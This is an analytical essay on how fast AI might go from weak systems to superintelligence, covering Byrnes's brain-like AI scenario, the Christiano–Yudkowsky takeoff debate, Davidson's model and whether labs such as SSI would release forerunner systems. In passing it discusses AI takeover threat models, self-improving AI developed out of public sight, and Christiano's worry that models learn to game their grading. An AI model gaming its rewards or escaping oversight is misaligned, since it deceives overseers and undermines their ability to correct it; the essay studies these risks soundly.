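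Another commenter hoped that such systems would "learn badly before they learn well", so that people could watch a machine teach itself and take the danger seriously in time. Byrnes expects the bad learning to happen while the programs are still too primitive to interest anyone but specialists. He also warns that continual learning would make safety tests less informative, because an AI might fail to understand something during the test and work it out the following week.

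Some researchers are working on more radical alternatives. According to Byrnes, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is trying to develop new learning algorithms, and others are already working out how to run brain-like algorithms efficiently on ordinary chips. Another active field, latent reasoning, aims to build models that think without putting their intermediate steps into words. A 2025 survey of it had 30 authors. None of this work has yet produced the kind of AI that Byrnes describes. He would expect to see this a few years before a sudden breakthrough, but we would also see it if no breakthrough were coming.

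### Why it would become useful so late

Imitation makes language models useful early. A half-trained model can produce passable sentences because it has seen so many of them. Byrnes contrasts this with a person, Alice, who hears a remark she doesn't understand. She says "huh?" and tries to work out what it means, whereas a language model would learn to repeat the remark in similar situations.

A program that learned like Alice would not have the fluency that language models get from human writing, so its developers could not sell it for that. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, where reaching human-level play took most of the work and going beyond it took very little more. He thinks any obstacle that could stop the new AI from becoming superintelligent would also stop it from using language well or doing intellectual work that language models can't do. By the time it got past those obstacles,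 its development would be nearly finished.

A new kind of AI would also have to compete with language models, and the better those models get, the longer it would seem irrelevant. A program that could read as well as a ten-year-old would have been amazing in 2015, but chatbot users wouldn't switch to it today. Byrnes compares the new AI's likely status to that of probabilistic programming, a branch of AI that most people ignore, though it has some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses.

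The most detailed reply came from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects a weaker version of any new paradigm to come first. Developers would probably combine it with language models, or train it on human text as well, to get something useful sooner. The new method would then improve existing products for some time before it could do everything alone.

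Byrnes responded with another story about Alice, in which a surgeon installs a module in her brain that makes her repeat whatever Bob says in the same situations. The module would probably get in the way of her understanding. Greenblatt answered that the brain's algorithm doesn't have to be able to use imitation directly, as long as engineers can find some way to use the data. The first version of AlphaGo, for example, started by imitating human games.

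Greenblatt's argument is stronger. Developers would have strong commercial reasons to try many combinations, and only one would have to work. But that combination would have to do things ordinary language models can't, or customers would have no reason to notice it.

Evolution is another reason to expect partial versions. It works in small steps, and each step usually has to help the animal that has it. One commenter therefore suggested that the brain's algorithm may combine something like 20 innovations, each useful without the later ones. Researchers who found only half of them might have a human-level AI that was extremely expensive to run, or one about as capable as an unskilled worker.

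Somebody replied with an analogy to a steam engine. Engineers developed the modern engine from cruder ones that also worked, but if you copy a modern engine piece by piece, it may not run until you fit the last piece. Similarly, if researchers invent the new algorithm gradually, they will probably have useful forerunners, but if they reverse-engineer the brain, they may have nothing useful until the whole algorithm works.

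### How much work would remain

A team of 15 could do thirty person-years of work in two years. Byrnes contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, which implies that the same progress will take millions of person-years of research.

He thinks recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard a system is to improve, will stay low from the first impressive result to superintelligence. Progress could then be very fast even if effort didn't increase and the AI did none of the research. Once a program learned as well as a person, its developers could give it more simulated neurons, run it faster, or make copies that pool what they learn.

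Byrnes anticipates an objection, in the style of Paul Christiano, that developers could also use speed, size and copying before human level to make up for an AI's other deficiencies. AI would then pass through human level slowly, with some strengths far ahead of its weaknesses. He replies that something would still have to slow it down, and he challenges critics to name a bottleneck that would let the new AI do impressive things but keep it from becoming superintelligent, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one. He adds that researchers stuck on a detail could look it up in the existing papers on how the brain works, which he puts at 100,000.

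Greenblatt suggested that the algorithm might be inefficient at first. The first version might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. A company with a large data centre could still run it and find it very useful. Closing the rest of the efficiency gap would then take time.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* expects the computing needed to match a level of ability that someone has already reached to fall about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. At 20-fold a year, a 1,000-fold gap in computing would close in roughly 2.3 years. It would take about ten years at 2-fold and about 16 months at 200-fold.

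The middle figure is close to the upper end of Byrnes's range of 0 to 2 years, so he and Greenblatt may disagree less about how long the process takes than about what exists when it starts. Greenblatt expects a costly system that can do valuable work, while Byrnes expects an obscure program that can't. But these rates come from language models, and a new paradigm could improve at a different speed.

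Byrnes doubts that language models are a good guide here. In July 2026 he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* calling it somewhat misleading to say, as many do, that their algorithms improve through a long series of small discoveries. Where this is true, he said, it reflects the models' dependence on data and computing, which a brain-like AI wouldn't share. The note points to a longer post from February, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

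Byrnes takes part of his evidence from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations in small experiments and could account for less than a 10-fold gain. They estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested contributed less than another 10-fold. The combined gain is under 100-fold, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained. Byrnes attributes most of this gap to two changes that help more as models grow: the switch to the transformer and a 2022 correction to the way developers set up large training runs.

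He also compares the cost of two models. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. A recent program called nanochat matches its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests how this might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Fitting the program to the hardware | 2.5 |
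| Better training data | 8 |
| All four multiplied | 600 |

Data is the largest factor in this guess. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes the same point about AI in general, arguing more from experience than from detailed evidence. (A commenter used the same Millidge's view of the cortex against Byrnes.) If a brain-like AI didn't depend on carefully chosen human text, its developers could skip the slow work of collecting and improving that text.

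This weakens the case for a long series of small discoveries, but it doesn't show that the final stretch would be short. Even in Byrnes's breakdown, better algorithms and a better fit to the hardware took seven years to save a factor of 12.5 together. His critics dispute whether a new kind of AI could do without the data and the expensive hardware. Byrnes doesn't think this sort of analogy is very strong evidence, and he says he has no experience of training language models.

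### One graphics card

In his most extreme estimate, Byrnes guesses that a consumer gaming card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and even train one from scratch. He bases this mostly on his views about which calculations the brain performs. He also notes that different learning methods get very different results from the same amount of computing, so the huge requirements of language models may be a poor guide to what a new method would need.

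He expects training to take a thousandth of the computing that developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the new AI would need about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. He thinks researchers would use something like ten H100s, data-centre chips that can each do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at best. Running at full speed, ten of them would finish in 2 million seconds, or 23 days, which roughly fits his guess of a couple of weeks.

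If he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once they knew the method, and governments could miss the training even if they inspected every large data centre.

Greenblatt agrees that human-level AI could eventually become very cheap, but doesn't expect it to start that way. He expects someone with a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, and expects this to happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Companies have already built such clusters for language models, so they could quickly switch them to a promising new method.

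Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a lifetime, 15 times Byrnes's figure for training. In 2025 that much computing cost roughly $200,000, and Greenblatt expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. This gives Byrnes some support, since small groups can now afford experiments on the scale of a human life. But they still have to find the right algorithm, and evolution went through an enormous number of brains before it produced ours.

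Counting operations may also overstate what graphics cards can do. The brain constantly passes signals between distant cells, and moving data is often harder for a computer than doing arithmetic. One commenter used an OpenAI model to estimate that matching the brain's traffic would take 5,000 modern chips. The commenter hadn't checked that figure, so it deserves little weight, but the difficulty of moving data is still a good reason to doubt an estimate as low as one card.

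Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to the most dramatic scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. This isn't a direct estimate of Byrnes's view, which allows up to two years for the transition. Greenblatt gave about 10% to the broader possibility that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there will be a sudden jump worth at least two years of normal AI progress. He also thought people working on AI safety somewhat underrate such jumps.

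### Why nobody would release it

From all this, Byrnes concludes that the new AI probably won't reach the public before it is superintelligent. He gives five reasons:

1. Until two years before superintelligence, or much less, it won't help with any intellectual work worth mentioning.
2. It will need so little computing that its developers won't have to earn money quickly to pay for more.
3. An engineer who spent a month preparing it for customers could spend that month making it much better instead.
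4. The developers may have safety or ethical concerns about releasing it.
5. They will need time to study it before they offer it to anyone, and customers will need more time to start using it.

He expects little internal deployment either, for the same reasons. Superintelligence may arrive while the developers are still testing and exploring what they have. The main exception he allows is robotics, where an early version might make some money without most people noticing.

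A careful developer could slow down and test each step. Byrnes thinks this would work only if one group were far ahead of everyone else and kept its algorithm secret. Even then, he expects the developer to gain months at best. If the method leaked, other groups could quickly build their own versions, but secrecy would also keep the public from learning anything.

Most of these reasons fail if the first working version is expensive to run. Suppose that Tarn needs 50,000 chips to run its brain-like system in 2029, and that the system can do the work of a good engineer. Tarn has large bills and something that customers would pay for, and its investors will want revenue. Its engineers can't improve the system quickly, because each experiment ties up a large part of the data centre. Tarn would then have good reason to sell access, or at least to use the system for its own research.

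The safety and ethical concerns would remain even then. Byrnes thinks an AI that worked on the same principles as a human brain would have a much stronger claim to be conscious than a language model does. A company that took this seriously might hesitate to rent out thousands of copies, even if it was losing a lot of money.

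## The case that weaker useful systems come first

Byrnes's scenario depends on AI staying useless until almost the end of its development. Paul Christiano thinks this rarely happens with a technology that many people are trying to profit from. He argues in his essay *Takeoff speeds* that a worse version of something is usually easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world almost as much and so be almost as valuable. Since many people are looking for profitable AI, he expects somebody to build the worse version as soon as it pays.

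Christiano also made this argument in terms of fundraising, in a passage of the essay that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated at length in writing. Suppose someone can raise $40 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth raising $20 billion for an AI that would only transform the world, and collecting six months of "absurd profits". By the same logic, there should have been a $10 billion version six months before that, and so on back to products people already use.

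Most of the dispute is about whether a slightly worse AI really would matter almost as much.

### The output test

Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. If he is right, output will grow about 19% a year for roughly four years before the first year of 100% growth. He wrote that if takeoff is sudden, growth will go from 3% a year to 3,000% "without stopping at 30%".

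Yudkowsky didn't accept even this description of his view. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, searched the history of world output for a doubling that came without an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. The year 1300 nearly qualifies, because output doubled over the next 300 years and had not doubled over the previous 1,200. But output had fallen since 1100, and the 1,200 years ending in 1200 did contain a doubling. The figures also show two apparent exceptions around the beginning of farming, but for that period they are little more than population estimates.

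The test depends on how fast AI grows as well as on how smoothly. In the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, one contributor considers a simple case in which AI can fully replace people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as all humans to producing three times as much, because the total then goes from two to four times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to the human level, so the total roughly doubled, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. The four-year doubling therefore comes before the first one-year doubling, as Christiano predicted.

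Now suppose that AI output grows tenfold every year. The first one-year doubling of world output starts when AI produces an eighth as much as people do, because the total then goes from 1.125 to 2.25 times human output. In the four years before, world output had grown by only about an eighth, so Christiano's prediction fails even though AI output grew at a steady rate.

### How often technologies jump

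In 2020, AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends, including ship size and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It counted an event as a discontinuity if it put a trend at least ten years ahead of the past rate of progress, and as a large one if the gap was more than a hundred years. Ten events were clearly large discontinuities. One was the steamship *Great Eastern*, which was far bigger than any earlier ship but failed commercially, so even a large jump can have little effect on the world.

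The first nuclear weapons are the example that worries people, because they raised the energy in a kilogram of explosive by about as much as 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have.

Christiano agrees that nuclear weapons are the best case against him, but in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* he notes that the jump in damage per dollar was much smaller. Including development costs, the bombs the United States made during the war did about as much damage per dollar as firebombing. By 1950, when it had more than a hundred, they were about ten times cheaper for the same damage. So it took roughly four years to make the weapons and another four for them to clearly overtake ordinary explosives, at a time when the economy doubled about every 20 years.

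He also thinks that physics explains the jump. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between for engineers to use, and the chain reaction makes it hard to save money by building a weak bomb. By contrast, weak AI systems are easy to build, and companies have sold many of them.

One commenter pointed out that AI is more worrying than nuclear weapons because a company with a working AI can copy it at once, though it still needs chips to run the copies. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted about four years, but factories needed years to produce bombs in quantity. In 1948 the country had barely a dozen, most of them unusable for lack of maintenance.

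AI has also had jumps. In a follow-up to the 2021 debate, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, discussed how far DeepMind's Go programs had broken the trend. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year. DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the best one of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at that rate in roughly five years. After allowing for extra hardware and some inflation in the ratings, Christiano put the program about ten years ahead of the trend. That would barely count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

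Christiano's explanation is that hardly anyone had spent money on Go before DeepMind did. He expects smaller jumps where many well-funded teams are already competing.

### Chain reactions and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky grants that weaker versions nearly always exist, but he doesn't think they have to be useful or come much earlier. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor started working in Chicago, the same pile of uranium and graphite was a reactor that almost worked.

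A reactor works if each neutron leads, on average, to at least one more. Yudkowsky compares two reactors with almost the same design, one averaging 0.999 and the other 1.001. If each starts with a million neutrons, after 10,000 generations the first has about 45 and the second has about 22 billion.

An AI that improves itself might have a similar threshold. Below it, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and progress gradually stops. Slightly above it, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, and the AI keeps getting better without help.

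Christiano replies that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. He also argues that AI should overtake human researchers once it can double its ability about as fast as they can, which takes them perhaps a year. He sees no reason why this would happen only once AI can do it in ten seconds.

All three agreed that an AI able to reach superintelligence by itself in two hours would come after one that needs two years. Christiano guessed that the time required would halve every year. Getting from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so the slower AI would appear about 13 years earlier and reach superintelligence about 11 years before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky doubted that they would appear even two years apart. If he is right, the faster AI could reach superintelligence first.

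Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano mainly disagreed about how long the first AI able to reach superintelligence on its own would take to get there. Today's AI, left alone, would never do so. Yudkowsky expects the first AI that could to take a short time, while Christiano expects it to take a long time. Christiano agreed that this was probably their main disagreement. They have no data to settle it, because nobody has yet built such an AI.

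Yudkowsky's favourite evidence comes from evolution. He says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology but far less than 10% of our impact on the world. Christiano answers that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe much of their success to groups and language, and that someone trying to build a human-like mind with a chimpanzee-sized brain might get one only somewhat worse than a person's.

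This doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's point that a small change in a brain's design can unlock many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. The same could still happen with AI. But the chimpanzee is a poor model for the AI product that would come just before such a jump. Language models were far worse than people at most jobs when they became popular, and customers still found uses for them.

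### Secrets

Christiano's argument also assumes that people know where to look. Yudkowsky borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea that innovators have to believe in secrets, meaning discoverable facts that few people know. If the path to superintelligence is such a secret, someone could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else had spent $100 million, even while the rest of the industry was spending far more on something slightly different.

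He thinks technology often develops like this. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane while others spent much larger sums on other ways to travel. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. Many companies were spending billions on better software in 2015, but nobody else had a team of about 15 people with Google's chips building something like AlphaGo.

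Christiano answers that big surprises become rarer as more money goes into a field, because people have already made the easy improvements. He estimated worldwide spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year in 2021 and expected it to grow to something like trillions. A rival would then have to beat an entire industry, which is much harder than beating a few hobbyists at Go. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

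Whether a field is crowded depends on how broadly it is defined. Few people were building aeroplanes in 1903, but many were working on balloons and airships. Similarly, AI as a whole is now extremely crowded, but work on the kind of brain-like AI that Byrnes expects is not. Christiano says that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in an important field people notice it and invest before it catches up. That is a good reason to expect some warning, but there may not be much if the new method needs as little money and work as Byrnes thinks.

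### Vaccines and houses

Yudkowsky also argued that AI could be very useful and still have little effect on the economy. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and most of the remaining time is spent getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly shorten the process. He also expected little effect from AI that could build better houses, because building them is illegal in many places.

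His other example was a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations. It would be almost worthless on ordinary roads. It could work very well in a new city with no other cars, but he didn't think anyone would be allowed to build one. He could imagine two years, or three months, with "strange half-genius systems running around" that still weren't allowed to do anything important.

Christiano and Cotra answered that early growth could come from factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips and shipping, which involve fewer regulators than housing and medicine, and often no consumers. Some countries might refuse to build these things, but Christiano thought it unlikely that all of them would. He expected computer hardware, software and the research behind them to make up 10–20% of the world economy by the time AI took over improving AI.

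By the end of the 2021 debate, he had concluded that Yudkowsky didn't really expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a highly profitable model, even if they could come out of nowhere with one that ended the world. This makes the disagreement hard to test, because if AI changes the economy slowly, it could be weak, or it could be powerful but delayed for years by bureaucracy.

### Odds and bets

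Christiano put the chance that his output test would fail at about 30%, and gave 10–20% to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagines. Yudkowsky didn't give an exact number, but he endorsed a colleague's summary in which the four-year doubling had far less than a 30% chance of coming first. According to the summary, it can come first only if AI becomes good enough to transform the economy, companies and regulators let it, and another four years pass without anyone building superintelligence.

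Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find anything to bet on. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky predicted "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand", which would make Yudkowsky's view nearly impossible to refute in advance. Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that the real world is messy and that he wasn't claiming to know what would happen before the end.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one clear disagreement, over whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky 16% or more. They agreed that Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit if it happened, because he had given it twice the probability. If it didn't, Christiano would get only an eighth of a bit, because 92% is not much more than 84%.

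*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano also offered a bet on growth, giving a 25% chance that the economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Four years of 10% growth would expand the economy by about 46%, so this is a much easier target than his doubling. The odds look low for someone who expects a boom, but they cover only a boom before 2045.

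### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the economics of AI, tried to quantify the gradual view in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. His model starts from effective compute, the amount of computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A company can get more of it by spending more, buying better chips or improving its algorithms.

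Davidson assumes that AI can do a larger share of human work as effective compute rises. Some of this work is designing chips and improving algorithms, so AI that helps with these tasks makes effective compute rise faster, which lets AI do still more. In his central estimate, AI that can do all human work takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20% of it.

According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the model predicts that AI will go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year. Covering a 10,000-fold gap in three years requires about 22-fold growth per year. The post compares this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

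Davidson distinguishes a takeoff in capability from a takeoff in impact. Takeoff in capability starts when AI is able to do 20% of the work, even if nobody is using it for that work. He measures takeoff in impact by AI's actual effect on the economy.

The gap between what AI can do and what it is used for could be large. Suppose AI can do 20% of all work in January 2028 and 100% in January 2031, and superhuman AI arrives in January 2032. If companies take four years to adopt whatever AI can do, AI will be doing only 20% of the work when superhuman AI arrives. The systems in between would have existed, and perhaps been on sale, but most workplaces would not yet be using them. This outcome is close to what Yudkowsky expects, even though each step in this scenario is gradual.

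The gap between building AI systems and putting them to use may also close as AI improves. Christiano argues that better systems will be quicker to deploy, because an AI that can do most of a job requires fewer changes to the workplace than one that can do a fifth of it.

### What has happened since 2021

Useful AI came first, as Christiano predicted. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants" at a time when he thought the existing one wasn't useful at all. Within a few years, Google was relying on AI for a good part of its new code. Most products built on language models didn't need a regulator's approval before launch. The obstacles Yudkowsky described have so far mattered much less for software than he feared they would for vaccines and houses.

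The leading developers are also close together, as the near-tie between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shows. You would expect this in a crowded field without big secrets, at least among the models companies have shown publicly. Reasoning models sped up progress, but several companies soon had them.

Yudkowsky's forecast was closer than Christiano's on mathematics. AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that the question had resolved in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano had said that this might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had also warned against reading too much into the result, since few people had been investing in automated proofs and his argument is about fields that many people are working on.

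World output has not doubled in four years, and growth is still near its usual rate. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that output would stay on trend, but it doesn't refute Christiano, because output hasn't doubled in one year either. The result will be known only when one of the two doublings happens, which will be too late to plan around it. Economic output is also a slow and disputed measure of AI.

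Christiano now sounds much less relaxed about the time available. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores, and that they are learning to game the grading instead of learning to help people.

He can believe this and still expect gradual progress. In 2021 he said his worry about AI's goals had almost nothing to do with takeoff speed. But three years would leave hardly any time for his four-year doubling. A four-year interval ending in November 2029 began in November 2025, and world output grew roughly 3% in its first year. To double by the end of the interval, output would have to grow about 25% in each of the remaining three years.

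In 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether his prediction would change if everything happened in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said that some of its important assumptions would then have failed and he wouldn't have much confidence in it. So if takeoff comes this soon, AI could progress as gradually as he expected without the economic boom.

### Why forerunners may stay out of sight

If Christiano is right, developers have a reason to build weaker systems and use them, but they may not let anyone else use them. Suppose that Tarn, the imaginary company, has a human-level system in 2028 that could earn $30 billion a year from customers. If Tarn expects to gain more by having the system design its successor, and has too few chips to do both, it will keep the system for itself. Christiano would still be right that a useful and profitable system came first, but the public would never have had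 access to it.

Christiano and Yudkowsky have both described futures in which the last forerunner of superintelligence could be inside a company. Christiano thinks AI will probably be used mostly to improve hardware and software. When Yudkowsky asked what he meant by things getting crazy, Christiano gave the example of Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. He noted that Google and its peers might by then be 10–20% of the American economy, so wide adoption "doesn't have to mean that many people". Yudkowsky imagined an AI that helps with a dozen experiments inside DeepMind and whose next version starts to improve itself. They disagree about how long the forerunner stage would last and how much money it would make.

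Products also lag behind prototypes. Yudkowsky expects the first dangerous system to be a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale, because turning a prototype into a product takes a lot of work. Christiano expects usefulness to rise smoothly, with steps whose size depends on "arbitrary decisions about when to release something".

A constant release lag matters more as progress speeds up. Christiano sketched a case in which AI output doubles every year until AI takes over the research, and then doubles in six months, three months, and so on. With a four-month lag, the public starts out with systems about 80% as productive as the developer's best. After 11¼ months of acceleration, the developer's best system has doubled in productivity four times, making it 16 times as productive as at the start. The public's best system is then about a sixth as productive as the developer's, even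 though the lag is still four months.

Competition might still force a release. If Tarn keeps its system to itself, a rival could sell a similar one and take all the customers. But the rival can also use its system for research, and it may fear falling behind if it uses its chips to serve customers instead.

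## Whether a developer could sell nothing until superintelligence

Competition and cost both push a developer to release its systems. So far, the money for chips, electricity and staff has come mostly from customers, or from investors who expect customers later. If nobody else will pay, a developer has to keep releasing products on the way to superintelligence, even if its managers would rather not.

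### What customers pay for

According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026), Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, and still made an operating loss of $567 million. Its operating costs for the quarter were therefore about $17.6 billion, and revenue from customers covered 97% of them. Without customers, it would have needed roughly $70 billion a year from investors, or somewhat less because it wouldn't have needed chips to serve customers.

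Anthropic had also committed itself to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, or a little under two years of revenue if it keeps growing by 47% a quarter, as it had just done. So the commitments make sense only if customers soon spend far more, which they are unlikely to do if Anthropic offers them only last year's models.

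Investors can fill large funding gaps. AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and was seeking about $30 billion more in October. But these investors are buying a share of future profits, and OpenAI's existing customers make those profits more believable. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) mentions that Anthropic was due to start selling shares to the public on November 19. Shareholders in a listed company see its revenue every three months, so they would soon notice if it stopped launching products.

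According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. That he makes this point suggests the company does face business pressure.

### A company with one product

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is the clearest test of whether a company can do without customers. Ilya Sutskever, who thinks that today's models generalize much worse than people, started it in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist. His cofounders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Fortune, 2024).

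On its website, Safe Superintelligence describes itself as the first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The founders wanted to avoid product cycles and keep safety and progress free from short-term commercial pressure.

Investors were willing to fund this plan. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) that SSI raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, though it had no revenue, product or published research. By July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion in total, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

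Investors have now funded a company for two years while it sold nothing, which disproves the simplest version of the revenue argument. But $7 billion would cover Anthropic's operating costs for only about five weeks, and nobody has yet funded a company of Anthropic's size that has no customers.

Sutskever thinks comparing total budgets is misleading, because a company with products has much less left for research than it seems. Suppose Tarn, the imaginary company, has $20 billion a year to spend on computing, and uses $12 billion to serve customers and $6 billion to train and polish its next products. The remaining $2 billion has to cover video, voice, robots and whatever else its researchers want to try. A lab that has no products and spends $1 billion on a single idea could easily outspend Tarn on that idea.

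In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wasn't convinced. He cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total. If SSI spread that money over three years, it would have $1 billion a year, and OpenAI could match it by putting a fifth of its experiments budget into the same kind of work.

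Sutskever answered that larger companies split their computing among many projects, and that showing a new idea works doesn't take the biggest computer. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program he helped create, needed two graphics chips. No experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64 chips. These discoveries were cheap, but they don't show that superintelligence would be, because getting from the transformer to GPT-4 took years of much greater spending.

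### Sutskever's second thoughts

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, Sutskever said "Maybe." In its favor, he said that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs, while a company that stays out can concentrate on research and release something only when it is ready.

His argument against this approach was that people can't grasp powerful AI by reading about it, because an essay on what AI will do has far less effect than an AI doing it. He said SSI might change its plan because superintelligence could take a long time to build, and because there is a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world. Patel added the safety argument that aeroplanes and software became more reliable mainly because people used them and fixed what went wrong.

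Sutskever said that over the past year he had come to place more importance on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance". He thinks even most people who work on AI can't imagine how powerful it will become, so somebody has to show them. He said only that this change of mind might affect SSI's plans.

He also said that even a straight shot would involve a gradual release, and that the only question is what to release first. He has in mind something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little but is eager to learn, and that people would send off to become a programmer or a doctor.

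That wouldn't count as a superintelligence by the definition used here, because a brilliant teenager who has never studied medicine doesn't surpass the best doctors. It would be closer to a human-level system, and customers would be working with it while it learned. SSI could therefore follow its plan exactly and still give the public a roughly human-level system before superintelligence.

The stage of deployment before superintelligence might be short. Suppose SSI sends copies of its system into a hundred professions, and each copy needs six months to become good at its job. If the copies can combine what they learn, as Patel suggested, SSI has a system that is good at all hundred jobs after six months. Patel pointed out that such a system could in effect become superintelligent even if nobody improved its design.

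### Nvidia's money and the August rumours

In July 2026 SSI announced a partnership with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In a joint announcement (NVIDIA, 2026), the companies confirmed an investment and said that access to Nvidia's newest systems would increase SSI's computing power tenfold. They still described SSI as a straight-shot lab. SSI expected the increase to take 12 months and explained on social media that "we reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

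The companies didn't disclose the size of the investment. The $5 billion figure in eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) comes from press reports.

Nvidia invested after a rare look at SSI's secret research, so its decision is some evidence that the research is promising. But Nvidia also sells the chips that labs like SSI use. If Nvidia invests $5 billion and SSI spends it all on chips that cost Nvidia $1.5 billion to make, the stake effectively costs Nvidia $1.5 billion, provided it couldn't have sold those chips to someone else. Nvidia makes other bets of this kind. In September, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) relayed a report that Nvidia might supply about half of that lab's $5–6 billion round. A chip maker can be more patient than most investors because it earns money from a lab long before the lab has any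 customers.

The rumours began in August, when Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. On August 25 Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, posted that he had access to a new model and called it the most important release of the year, but didn't name the developer. 机器之心 reported that people quickly connected his post with SSI and with an unverified story that a smaller lab had made a breakthrough in continual learning.

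Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) expected a launch within days and reported that investors were believed to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Baker and Casado did make their remarks, but everything about the model itself was hearsay, and both men would profit from excitement about SSI. No launch appears to have followed by early December.

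If SSI releases a language model, the best-known straight shot will have become an ordinary company whose first product came late. If it doesn't, outsiders will still have trouble telling what it has developed. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a sceptical commentary, suggests that SSI's secrecy may simply hide a lack of original ideas. It also mentions Vicarious and Numenta, two earlier research-first companies that never turned their research into successful products. DeepMind took ten years to produce its first model of major practical use, the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and Google funded it for most of that time.

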